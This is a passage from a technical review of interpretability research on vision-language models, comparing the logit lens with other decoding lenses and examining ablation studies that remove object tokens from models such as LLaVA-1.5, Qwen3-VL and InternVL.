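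Printed words make a cleaner test than objects, because a picture of the word "bridge" has one correct reading, with no synonyms or parts. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, rendered passages of text as images and checked at which layers the words in a patch entered the top five readouts in Qwen3-VL. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the words began to appear at layer 24. The rate at which they appeared reached half its maximum at layer 30 and peaked at layers 32 to 34. Enlarging the image changed how many words became readable, but not the layers at which they did. The peak rate was 15% at the original size, 27% at two and a half times the size, and 20% at five times.

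Shi also tested unrelated control words, a kind of control that Neo and colleagues' count lacks. These reached the top five only about 2% of the time, so the real words are clearly readable above chance. But even in the best case, the real words were missing from roughly three quarters of the readouts, despite an unambiguous target and a top-five rule. Requiring the exact class word therefore can't be the only reason match rates are low.

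Shi ran the same test on three other sizes of Qwen3-VL. The half-peak came at layer 23 of 28 in the 2-billion-parameter model, 27 of 36 in the 4-billion model and 60 of 64 in the 32-billion model. Shi also studied InternVL3.5 but did not run the logit lens test on it, so the paper doesn't show whether the pattern holds for that family.

Neo and colleagues found that some patches in Qwen2-VL decode to the right word even in early layers, and attributed this to a cross-attention adapter. That explanation is doubtful, because the cross-attention adapter belonged to the original Qwen-VL, and Qwen2-VL's developers instead describe a small feed-forward network that merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors. Training may matter more, since Qwen2-VL's developers trained the entire model on a very large body of images and text, whereas LLaVA-1.5 saw about 1.2 million examples.

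### The results on one scale

The depths below are layer numbers divided by the model's total number of layers, which makes the results easier to compare. They use each study's own numbering, so a depth could shift by about three percentage points depending on whether the study counts from zero or includes the input as a layer.

| Study | Model | Data | Measure | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
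| Jiang, Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | One picture | Words fit their patches | 19–26 of 32 | 59–81% |
| Shi | Qwen3-VL-4B | Printed passages | Half of peak top-five rate | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 170 COCO images | Average best layer for class word | 25.7 of 33 | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 500 GQA images | Highest emergence rate | 25 of 32 | 78% |
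| Wei and colleagues | Probably InstructBLIP-13B | 400 COCO and 400 Winoground images | Highest caption-word recall (rise starts at layer 10) | About 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Shi | Qwen3-VL-2B | Printed passages | Half of peak top-five rate | 23 of 28 | 82% |
| Shi | Qwen3-VL-8B | Printed passages | Half of peak top-five rate | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Neo and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | 253 COCO images | Average best layer for class word | 25.1 of 29 | 87% |
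| Shi | Qwen3-VL-32B | Printed passages | Half of peak top-five rate | 60 of 64 | 94% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 500 GQA images | Highest emergence rate | Final (28 of 28) | 100% |

In every study, readouts are clearest in the second half of the backbone, and in most they are clearest about three quarters of the way through or later. The evidence is best for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where two different measures on different images both give about layer 25. Shi's values for Qwen3-VL are the layers where the readout reaches half its peak, so the peaks themselves come later.

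Results differ for the last few layers. In Wei and colleagues' curve, recall falls after layer 32 of 40. Patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B also decode best well before the final layer, but those in Qwen2.5-VL decode best at the final layer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the last layers stop encoding the image and prepare the output. At an image position, a guess at what comes next could then replace a name for the patch. This would explain the decline, but not why Qwen2.5-VL doesn't show one.

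These depths show where a hidden state lines up with the unembedding matrix, which may be many layers after the information arrives. In the Qwen3-VL models where the ordinary logit lens works only in late layers, Feucht and colleagues could read objects at layer 0 with a different lens, and Krojer and colleagues recovered sensible phrases from layers where the logit lens returned noise.

### Why "middle" and "late" overlap

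Researchers use "middle" and "mid-to-late" for different ranges of layers, and sometimes use both for the same range. Jiang, Chen and colleagues call layers 5 to 26 of 32 "middle", which is more than two thirds of the model and includes all the layers where their readouts make sense. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) calls layers 20 to 27 "mid-to-late", based on how strongly object words attend to the image. Wei and colleagues call layers 10 to 32 "middle", while Wei's thesis uses "mid-to-late" for a rise that starts at about the same layer.

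Neo and colleagues don't label layers consistently either. They say that readable words appear in the "late" layers, but describe the average best layer, 25.7, as "mid-to-late". In their attention-blocking experiments, "middle to late" means layers 15 to 24 and "late" means layers 21 to 31, so 25.7 would be late.

Labels such as "middle" differ partly because they come from different measurements. In a study of attention, "middle" may mean the layers where the model attends to the image most, while in a study of readouts it may mean the layers where words begin to appear. The ranges also depend on whether a study reports the start of a rise, its halfway point or its peak. Layer numbers alone don't solve this when models differ in depth, because layer 25 is 78% of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B, 63% through the 13-billion-parameter version and 39% through Qwen3-VL-32B.

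## The logit lens compared with other ways of decoding the same tokens

When the logit lens returns nonsense for an early layer, either the model hasn't yet identified what the patch shows, or the hidden state represents it in a form the lens can't decode. Decoding the same hidden states with other methods helps distinguish these explanations.

Krojer and colleagues tried three alternatives: comparing image tokens with the model's input embeddings, adding a trained correction to the logit lens, and comparing image tokens with hidden states from ordinary text (LatentLens). They found far more readable image tokens in early layers than the logit lens shows, though they scored the readouts generously.

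### How the alternatives work

The logit lens scores a hidden state against each vocabulary entry's row in the unembedding matrix W. Two of the alternatives use other reference vectors instead of these rows.

A language model also has an *input embedding* for each vocabulary entry, the vector it feeds into the first layer when that entry occurs in a text. The adapter's output enters the model at the same point, so a researcher can check which input embeddings it most resembles. Krojer and colleagues call this method EmbeddingLens. It ranks the entries by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This measure depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

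A word's input embedding is the same in every sentence. "Bank" has one embedding, whether the text is about rivers or money. After a few layers, the hidden state at "bank" also reflects the words before it. LatentLens uses hidden states of this kind as its reference vectors:

1. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model as plain text. The descriptions come from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described regions of photographs.
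2. They stored hidden states from eight layers, keeping up to 20 examples of each vocabulary entry per layer.
3. For each image token, they find the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity, whichever layer those come from, and return the matching words with their descriptions.

The toy model from earlier shows how much the reference vectors matter. Suppose the hidden state at a patch of the dog is (0, 5, 0) in an early layer. The logit lens normalises it to about (0, 1.73, 0).

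| Word | Row of W | Logit | Input embedding | Cosine | State in layer-8 text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 0) | 1.7 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.58 | (1, 4, 0) | 0.97 |
| grass | (0, 1, 4) | 1.7 | (0, 1, 1) | 0.71 | (0, 2, 3) | 0.55 |
| the | (−1, 2, 1) | 3.5 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.00 | (3, 1, 1) | 0.30 |

The logit lens returns "the", EmbeddingLens returns "grass", and LatentLens returns "dog", all from the same vector.

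The remaining alternative, Tuned Lens, keeps W but corrects the hidden state before multiplying. Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed it for text models in 2023. The corrected state is

h + A · h + b,

where training finds a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. The training goal is to make each layer's readout match the model's own final prediction at the same position. This works if early layers already hold that prediction in slightly different coordinates. At image positions the goal itself is questionable, because nothing in the model's training required the final prediction there to describe the patch. A perfect correction would faithfully reproduce whatever the last layer predicts, including nonsense.

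### Fifteen models and an AI judge

Krojer and colleagues built nine models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained the adapters on detailed image captions and kept the language models frozen, so any resemblance between image tokens and text at the input must come from the encoder and the adapter. They also tested six released models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

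For each of the nine trained models, they decoded 100 randomly chosen patches at each of nine layers with the logit lens, EmbeddingLens and LatentLens, producing 24,300 sets of five words. They gave GPT-5 each set along with the image, which had a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. GPT-5 sorted any related words into the concrete, abstract and global categories described earlier. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words fell into any category.

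To check GPT-5's judgments, the researchers labelled 1,020 sets themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them on 84.4%, a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement, and these two figures imply that chance alone would have given about 51% agreement. GPT-5 therefore applied the categories much as the researchers did, but the check doesn't test whether the categories themselves are too broad. The kappa also pools all three lenses, so GPT-5 could have been more generous to one of them.

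With 100 patches, a share near 68% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between individual models and layers could be due to chance.

### Other lenses find words where the logit lens doesn't

Averaged over the 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens.

The gap between the logit lens and LatentLens is mostly in the early layers. In the nine trained models, the logit lens stayed below 25% there, while LatentLens gave 60% to 85% for almost every model from the input onwards. In the late layers of the OLMo models, the logit lens reached 60% to 80%, about the same as LatentLens. The overall average hides this late improvement because five of the nine layers that Krojer and colleagues sampled (0, 1, 2, 4 and 8) are in the first quarter or so of the network.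 The logit lens results rose sharply in the late layers of six models, but not in Llama 3 with DINOv2 or SigLIP, or in Qwen2 with SigLIP.

The share of image tokens that were interpretable with EmbeddingLens depended heavily on the language model. It was 34% to 62% in the OLMo models, 20% to 50% in the Llama 3 models, and less than 20% in the Qwen2 models. A researcher who tried EmbeddingLens only on Qwen2 would naturally have concluded that image tokens don't resemble words at the input.

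LLaVA-1.5-7B follows the general pattern. LatentLens averaged 55% to 62% on this model and Qwen2-VL-7B, while the other two lenses averaged 11% to 35% on most of the released models. LatentLens did worst on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, at 33% to 35%.

Krojer and colleagues tried Tuned Lens on four of their trained models, the three where the logit lens had done worst and the one where it had done best.

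| Model | Logit lens | Tuned Lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

Tuned Lens gave a small gain in one model and a loss in the other three. This fits the concern about its training objective, but the result for OLMo with CLIP suggests a problem with the training as well. In that model, Tuned Lens scored higher than the logit lens in the early layers but 31 to 44 points lower in layers 24 to 31. Leaving the correction at zero, where training starts, would have matched the logit lens's scores. These results therefore only weakly support the claim that no learned correction could work.

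The stronger support for the main finding comes from a different group, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), who used no AI judge. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, they compared the logit lens with nearest input embeddings on COCO images. They counted an object's annotated label as recovered only if it was among the top five words for at least one image token. Input embeddings recovered more labels than the logit lens in the shallow and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 (both sizes), InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

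Under this stricter rule, though, few tokens were readable. At the input, only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box had the object's label among their five nearest input embeddings. The share rose quickly and levelled off at around 10% after layer 7. Much of the difference between these figures and Krojer and colleagues' much higher ones therefore comes from the scoring. But the lenses rank in the same order under both scoring rules. In early layers, the logit lens misses words that can be found by using a different set of reference vectors.

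### Decoding with the model's own attention heads

Feucht and colleagues used another method to read words from early layers. Their *verbalization lens* is built from attention heads, the units within each attention step that copy information from one position to another. Each head uses one matrix to select what to copy and another to write it at the new position.

They began with transcription, which has clear right answers. They pasted random English words onto photographs, asked models to transcribe them, and ranked the attention heads by how strongly each one's output pointed to the correct word. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with an average destroyed the models' ability to transcribe, while replacing those of the same number of random late-layer heads did less damage. When they forced the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, where there was no text, the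 model wrote "feathers".

To turn this into a lens, they multiplied each head's two matrices together and added up the results, which gives a single matrix L. The readout is then

W · Norm(L · h).

This calculation approximates what the selected heads would write if they all attended to the state h. Most of these heads are in late layers, so they do not normally receive a state from layer 0. The calculation still returned sensible words from layer 0 onwards.

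On COCO images, the highest score for an object's name across all image tokens almost perfectly separated images with the object from those without it at every layer, including layer 0. The lens was much worse at locating the object. Its overlap score was 0.249 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 0.190 for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.223 and 0.161 for the ordinary logit lens. Even randomly chosen heads scored 0.167 in the larger model.

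LatentLens did poorly on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, but Feucht and colleagues' verbalization lens scored 40.5 points higher on that model with the same kind of AI judge. On the other models, the two methods scored about the same. If LatentLens had been the only alternative to the logit lens, the early and middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT-34B would have looked unreadable. Krojer is an author of both papers, so their agreement on the other models isn't independent confirmation.

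### Early image tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens can match an image token to text from a different layer, and Krojer and colleagues recorded which layers the matches came from. Image tokens at the input were closest to text from the middle layers rather than the earliest layers, where a state mostly reflects the identity of a single word. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of these matches came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, layer 16 gave the closest matches for image tokens at every depth. In all six released models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens at the input also matched text from later layers, but after the input they matched text from roughly their own layer.

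Krojer and colleagues call this the *Mid-Layer Leap*. They suggest that the vision encoder and adapter have already combined each image patch with its context, as a language model's first layers do for each word. For example, CLIP's output for a patch of fur reflects the dog and garden around it, much as the early layers' output for "bank" reflects the surrounding sentence about money.

The leap can be measured only approximately because the stored text states come from just eight layers. A match to layer 16 means that layer 16 was closer than layer 8 or 24. The collection also leaves out the input embeddings, so image tokens could match layers 1 and 2 but not the embeddings themselves. More fundamentally, states from one layer might be close to almost any vector, because a few unusually large values could dominate the comparison. Krojer and colleagues checked for this and found no systematic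 sign of it.

They also measured how similar tokens remain to their own input across layers. In the trained models, this cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens, but often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers for image tokens.

Vector length explains at least part of this difference. Each layer's update turns a long vector less than a short one. If an update of length 10 is at right angles to a vector of length 10, the new vector's similarity to the old one is 0.71. If the original vector has length 100, the similarity is 0.995. Image tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens in Krojer and colleagues' models. Fan and colleagues tested the effect by shrinking the adapter's output to a hundredth of its length. The early layers then changed image tokens about as much as they change text tokens, but the model understood images less well. They conclude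 that the adapter learns to produce long vectors to carry image information past the early layers. The drop in image understanding doesn't prove this on its own, because the model had never trained on such short image vectors.

### Whether the model gradually turns patches into words

If words for a patch's content are readable at layer 0, as in the newer results, the vision encoder and adapter must have supplied much of that content. The late rise in the logit lens curves in the previous section would then mostly reflect a change of format, as the backbone converts existing information to match the output vocabulary. This makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to the backbone working out step by step, from raw visual material, what each patch shows.

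Fan and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B support the same conclusion. They trained versions of the model in which image tokens skip the first layers of the backbone. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the normal model, 53.3 when image tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The model can evidently do without several early layers of image processing, though other parts of the model may have learned to do some of that processing during retraining.

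They also trained a version in which attention never updates the image tokens, so the tokens can't exchange information inside the backbone. Scores on general questions stayed at 58.7, and those on tests of object hallucination rose slightly, from 61.1 to 62.0. Scores for locating a described object fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Most of the mixing between patches needed to name what is in a picture seems to happen before the backbone, but working out which object a description refers to needs more mixing inside it.

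Still, the backbone does change the image tokens. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, 36% of the vector's squared length (1 − 0.8²) lies outside the input vector's direction, which is enough for a layer to add a new word. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of object tokens matching their label rose from 2% to 10% over the first seven layers, even when Fan and colleagues compared every layer with the same input embeddings. In the models whose image tokens entered late, the share rose similarly over the remaining layers.

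The small change in image tokens across layers may also depend on freezing the language model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was trained on images, the similarity of image tokens to their own input fell from 0.96 in the first layers to 0.10 by the end. Fan and colleagues report little change in the shallow layers of LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was also trained on images. The most defensible version of the gradual account is therefore that image tokens enter the language model with much of their meaning, and the model adds to it and brings it closer to output words.

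### How far to trust the 68%

GPT-5's instructions said it could accept a word as abstractly related if it was "deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". The LatentLens words it accepted most often on this basis were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which would fit a large share of photographs. About 65% of the accepted words were concrete, but the marked region covered nine patches, so the thing a word named might be visible only in a patch next to the one that produced the word.

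Two side experiments by Krojer and colleagues indicate roughly how often a weak readout can pass. After 100 training steps, when the adapter for OLMo and CLIP had seen only 800 examples, GPT-5 accepted about 12% of tokens, the rate expected if each of the five words had an independent 2.5% chance of passing. In the second experiment, a model was trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. GPT-5 still accepted 38% of its tokens, because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". After normal caption training, the acceptance rate for OLMo and CLIP was clearly higher, at 72%, but some of those tokens probably also passed because of equally generic words.

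The image tokens of the models with DINOv2 were about as interpretable as those of the CLIP and SigLIP models, but their captions scored only 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, against 6.6 to 7.1 for the others. On a picture of printed text, LatentLens returned the printed words with CLIP, but general words such as "screenshot" with DINOv2. Both readouts count as interpretable, although only the CLIP readout would help transcribe the text.

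LatentLens also had an advantage in presentation because it could return whole words, while the other lenses returned fragments, which are harder to recognise even when correct. GPT-5 received only words, without the surrounding descriptions, which made the comparison fairer but did not remove this advantage.

The readouts also depend on which descriptions are stored. Visual Genome's annotators mostly named objects, and nouns make up 45% to 50% of the words that LatentLens returns. Specialist images, such as medical scans, would have few suitable descriptions to match. For 20 image tokens, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o write new phrases to find a closer match than the stored ones. In seven cases the top word changed, in one from "beef" to "meats". The changes they show are small, but such changes make it risky to rely on the exact word.

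The full description needs even more caution. When the researchers compared 50 descriptions with the matched word alone, the extra text helped in 64% of cases and misled in 8%. But each description was written about some other photograph. If the best match for a patch is "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", that is some evidence of a clock on a tower, but very little evidence that the clock is gold.

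Krojer and colleagues acknowledged to their reviewer that they hadn't established that any of these readings affect a model's answers. Feucht and colleagues went further by using the verbalization lens to edit hidden states in Qwen3-VL models, which changed what the models described.

### What a failed or successful readout shows

If the logit lens returns code fragments for a patch of the dog at layer 3, the hidden state doesn't point towards the output vector for "dog" at that layer. The model may still have identified the dog, because in many models another lens would find a related word in the same state. Failure in a late layer is only slightly more informative. In Llama 3 with SigLIP, the logit lens averaged 7% across layers on tokens where LatentLens averaged 62%.

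If a token barely changes from image to image, that is more direct evidence that it holds nothing about the image than an unreadable decoded word would be. Fan and colleagues averaged the register tokens in CLIP's output within each of 1,000 images and found that the averages were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. After the adapter, their closest input embedding was the fragment "igh". The averages could still differ slightly between images, and averaging hides differences between individual tokens.

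This example also shows that a readout can repeat a word consistently, as it does with "Igh", without describing anything. Before treating a repeated word as a description of the patch, a researcher should check that it disappears when the picture changes.

A successful readout supports a stronger conclusion. If the logit lens returns "dog" on the dog's patches in layer 25, and much less often on the grass or in pictures without dogs, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes the dog. Nobody trained the lens to find dogs, so the result can't come from the decoder learning the task itself. However, "dog" could still be a guess at the next word, as with "so potato" on the printed word "couch".

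If "dog" first appears at a given layer, that information arrived at that layer or an earlier one. The readout doesn't show that the model uses it when it answers.

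## Removing image tokens and watching the answer change

A direct way to test whether the model uses the dog's image tokens is to remove them and ask the question again. Neo and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5, and later groups repeated the experiment with more images, newer models, video, and questions about where objects are.

### Replacing a token with an average one

Deleting image tokens would shift every later token to a new position, which could confuse the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the object. Neo and colleagues therefore use mean ablation, which keeps each position and replaces its content. If e(i) is the adapter's output at position i, and S is the set of positions to ablate, the language backbone receives

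e′(i) = ē if i is in S, and e(i) otherwise.

Here ē is the average of about 29 million image tokens from ImageNet. To remove the dog in the earlier example, we would set S to the dog's sixteen positions. The other 560 image tokens and the question would stay the same.

The average token isn't a completely neutral replacement, because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. The backbone might therefore react to the replacement itself as well as to the missing dog. Ablating randomly chosen tokens helps check for this, because they receive the same replacement.

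### Images where the model has to see the object

A model can sometimes name an object from context alone, because a desk with a keyboard and a monitor probably also has a mouse. Neo and colleagues reduced this problem in two steps. They first chose simple images from COCO's training set, with fewer than four annotated objects and only one example of the target object, which covered 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels. They give this as 2–4% of the image, which would be right for a 224 by 224 pixel image, but it is less than 1% of a typical 640 by 480 COCO photograph.

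They then covered the target with noise and showed the model both versions. They kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the masked version. This left 4,318 images.

The filter makes the experiment cleaner by excluding every object that the model could name from the surroundings. But this also makes the images less typical, so the results probably overstate how much an ordinary answer depends on an object's own tokens.

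They tested the model in three ways:

- **Description.** They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether it still mentioned the object.
- **Yes/no.** They asked "Is there a [object] in this image?" and checked whether "Yes" became "No".
- **Question answering.** They wrote questions for 100 images, such as "What is on the truck?", began the model's reply with "It is a", and compared the next word before and after ablation.

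In each case, the score is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. A higher score means more damage, although the caption to the results incorrectly states the opposite.

### Choosing which tokens to remove

Neo and colleagues tried removing the object tokens alone and removing them together with a buffer, the ring of image tokens around the object. The dog fills a block of 4 by 4 patches, so a buffer one token wide extends it to 6 by 6, or 36 tokens, 20 of which show background. A buffer two tokens wide extends it to 8 by 8, or 64 tokens. In the real images, the averages were 12.6 tokens for the object alone, 33.4 with the narrower buffer and 60 with the wider one.

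For comparison, they removed register tokens, random tokens, and the tokens rated most important by Integrated Gradients. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 to estimate how much each part of an input contributes to one output number. The method gradually changes a neutral input into the real one, averages the output's slope with respect to each part along the way, and multiplies that average by how much that part changed.

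Suppose the output is a² + b, and the inputs move from zero to a = 2 and b = 1. The slope for a rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so a contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The slope for b is always 1, so b contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The two contributions add up to the whole output, 5.

For LLaVA, the output is the score for "Yes" when the question asks whether the object is in the image. Neo and colleagues approximated the average with 50 steps and removed the tokens with the largest contributions. Some of these tokens can be object tokens, and the paper doesn't report how many are. The comparison therefore shows whether an object's location identifies the important tokens better than the gradients do, but it doesn't compare object tokens with background tokens.

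### What happened in LLaVA-1.5

The percentages below show the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The token counts for the object and its buffers are averages over the images used for descriptions and yes/no questions.

| Tokens removed | Number | Description | Yes/no | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and one-token buffer | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
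| Object and two-token buffer | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| High-gradient | 20 | 33.3% | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| High-gradient | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| High-gradient | 60 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 71.1% |
| High-gradient | 100 | 76.9% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| Register | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Location is a better guide than gradients to which image tokens the answer depends on. Removing the object's tokens and a one-token buffer around them, about 33 tokens in total, did roughly as much damage as removing 100 high-gradient tokens. In the fairest comparison, where both methods removed 60 tokens on average, removing the object with a two-token buffer did more damage on all three tests. Replacing 40 random tokens with the average token had almost no effect, so the replacement itself does little harm.

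According to the abstract, accuracy fell "by over 70%" when Neo and colleagues removed "object-specific tokens". This figure appears to be the 71.8% for descriptions with the one-token buffer. More than half of the tokens removed in that condition were in the buffer around the object. Removing only the object tokens broke a third of the descriptions and about one in seven of the yes/no answers.

The yes/no scores are probably lower because LLaVA tends to answer yes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured this tendency on images from which they had digitally erased an object. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 models wrongly answered yes 56% to 70% of the time when asked whether the object was there, but wrongly listed it only 27% to 45% of the time when asked to list the objects in the image. A model with this tendency may keep answering "Yes" after most of the evidence for the object is gone. The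 question-answering format has the opposite effect, because "It is a" forces the model to name something even when little evidence of the object remains.

### The percentages point to about 40 images

The filtered set has 4,318 images, but the percentages for LLaVA-1.5 appear to come from a much smaller test. Apart from the random rows, every percentage for descriptions and yes/no questions matches a fraction with a denominator of 39. For example, 33.33% is 13/39, 71.79% is 28/39 and 51.28% is 20/39. The random rows for descriptions fit a denominator of 41 instead, with 2.44% equal to 1/41 and 24.39% equal to 10/41.

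This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 40 of the roughly 10,000 possible percentages with two decimal places are thirty-ninths. The number of images could be a larger multiple of 39, such as 78, but then about half of the results would be odd multiples of 1/78, and none are.

The question-answering figures are all multiples of 1/90. The score counts only initially correct answers, and the model probably got 90 of the 100 questions right. The multiples of 1/39 are harder to explain. Neo and colleagues posted the paper in October 2024 and revised it in April 2025, but in the revised version they don't explain why 4,318 images would produce results based on about 40.

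With 28 failures in 39 images, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 56% to 83%. Removing 40 high-gradient tokens caused 19 failures, which gives an interval of 34% to 64%, so the two intervals overlap. Both conditions use the same images, so an image-by-image comparison might show whether the rates differ, but that would require the individual results. The difference is clearer for question answering. Removing the object and its one-token buffer broke 78 of 90 answers (78% to 92%), while removing 40 high-gradient tokens broke 45 (40% to 60%).

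The same paper has stronger evidence from LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a smaller language backbone. The LLaVA-Phi percentages are consistent with samples of 1,140 images for descriptions and 488 for yes/no questions. Removing the object tokens and a one-token buffer broke 82.9% of the descriptions and 86.5% of the yes/no answers, while removing 40 high-gradient tokens broke 61.5% and 26.6%. The small LLaVA-1.5 sample therefore makes that model's exact figures uncertain, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the overall pattern.

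### A larger test with three models

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 2,248 objects in 1,720 images. They used COCO's validation set, which none of the models had trained on, and corrected its annotations first. To filter out guesses from context, they erased each object and filled the gap with realistic background instead of noise. They kept only the objects that passed this check in all three models.

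In the classification task, the models had to list the objects in the image, choosing from COCO's categories. In the localisation task, they had to give the coordinates of a box around a named object. The localisation score is the share of boxes whose overlap with the correct box meets a threshold, averaged over a lenient, a medium and a strict threshold.

The table shows classification accuracy, so here a lower number means more damage.

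| Tokens removed | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and one-token buffer | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Object and two-token buffer | 10.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Similar number of high-gradient tokens | 44.0% | 49.2% | 71.0% |
| Similar number of random tokens | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| Register | 59.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% |

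The two rows above the last one use 8% of all image tokens for the LLaVA models and 16% for InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues treat these amounts as comparable to the number of object tokens.

Removing only the object tokens made LLaVA-1.5-7B lose about two thirds of its correct classifications, twice the share that Neo and colleagues found for descriptions. Localisation fell by a larger share, from 35.3% to 5.9%. The pattern also held on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, where classification accuracy fell from 73.4% to 31.4% without the object tokens, but only to 73.0% without the same number of random tokens.

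The filter kept only objects that each model had identified, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B classified only 58.1% of them correctly before any ablation. The reason is unclear, but presumably the filter used a different question from the final test.

Integrated Gradients did poorly here. Removing the 48% of image tokens it ranked highest left LLaVA-1.5-7B's classification accuracy at 32.3%, and removing just the 8% that overlapped the object lowered accuracy more. A method that ranked the object's tokens near the top would have included nearly all of them in that 48%. Integrated Gradients is therefore a weaker baseline than it seemed in the earlier experiment, so the comparison with random tokens is more informative.

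### The same experiment on video

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to video with LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, two successors to LLaVA-1.5. They took questions from STAR, a benchmark about everyday actions, and kept those that the model answered correctly with the relevant object visible and wrongly with it masked. Each clip has several frames, so an object covers 354 tokens on average, many more than in a photograph.

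In the video version of LLaVA-NeXT, removing the object tokens left 17.3% of the open-ended answers correct, while removing 900 random tokens left 89.3%. For yes/no questions, the figures were 62.3% and 98.4%. The video version of LLaVA-OneVision still got 60.8% of the open-ended questions right without the object tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this large difference between the models.

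The paper's most striking number, a 92.6% drop, includes a buffer, as does the "over 70%" figure. The paper attributes the drop to replacing 573 object tokens, but in its table the drop comes from replacing the object plus a two-token buffer, an average of 634 tokens in total.

### Why the ring around the object matters

Neo and colleagues kept only images where covering the object's pixels with noise made the model fail. On these images, replacing the object's tokens made it fail on only a third of the descriptions. This is probably because noise removes the object before CLIP processes the image, while the tokens are replaced after CLIP has mixed information between patches, when some information about the object has already reached other tokens.

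Much of the information about the object seems to end up in nearby tokens, since removing the adjacent tokens as well more than doubles the damage. This is probably not just because 21 more tokens are removed, since removing 40 random tokens broke only one description in 41. Luck may also explain why a few descriptions survive the removal of the object tokens, because some images will have passed the filter only when the model happened to miss an object it could usually guess.

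The ring adds less when the object covers more tokens:

| Study | Model and task | Object tokens | Correct answers lost without the object | Lost without the object and one-token buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, description | 12.6 | 33% | 72% |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, classification | About 46 | 67% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT (video), open-ended | 354 | 83% | 88% |

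Leakage would produce this trend. Information about every object leaks into neighbouring tokens, but a small object has many neighbouring tokens for each token of its own. The studies also differ in their models, questions and rules for choosing object tokens, so the trend is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count only patches that lie fully inside the object's bounding box, which still includes some background.

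Another possible explanation is that the ring contains helpful context, such as the plate under a slice of cake. The filter excludes images where context alone is enough, but context could still help the model interpret a faint trace of the object. A small error in matching the annotations to the token grid would also have the same effect, because part of the object would then lie in the ring.

Removing only the ring and leaving the object in place would help separate these possibilities. If the model then answered normally, the ring would matter only once the object tokens are gone. Neither Neo and colleagues nor Schaumlöffel and colleagues report this test.

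### Why removing the middle of an object does little

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shrank the ablated area, removing the middle of the object but leaving its outer tokens intact. With the area shrunk by one token, ablation reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's classification accuracy only from 58.1% to 55.3%. With the area shrunk by two tokens, accuracy was 57.8%.

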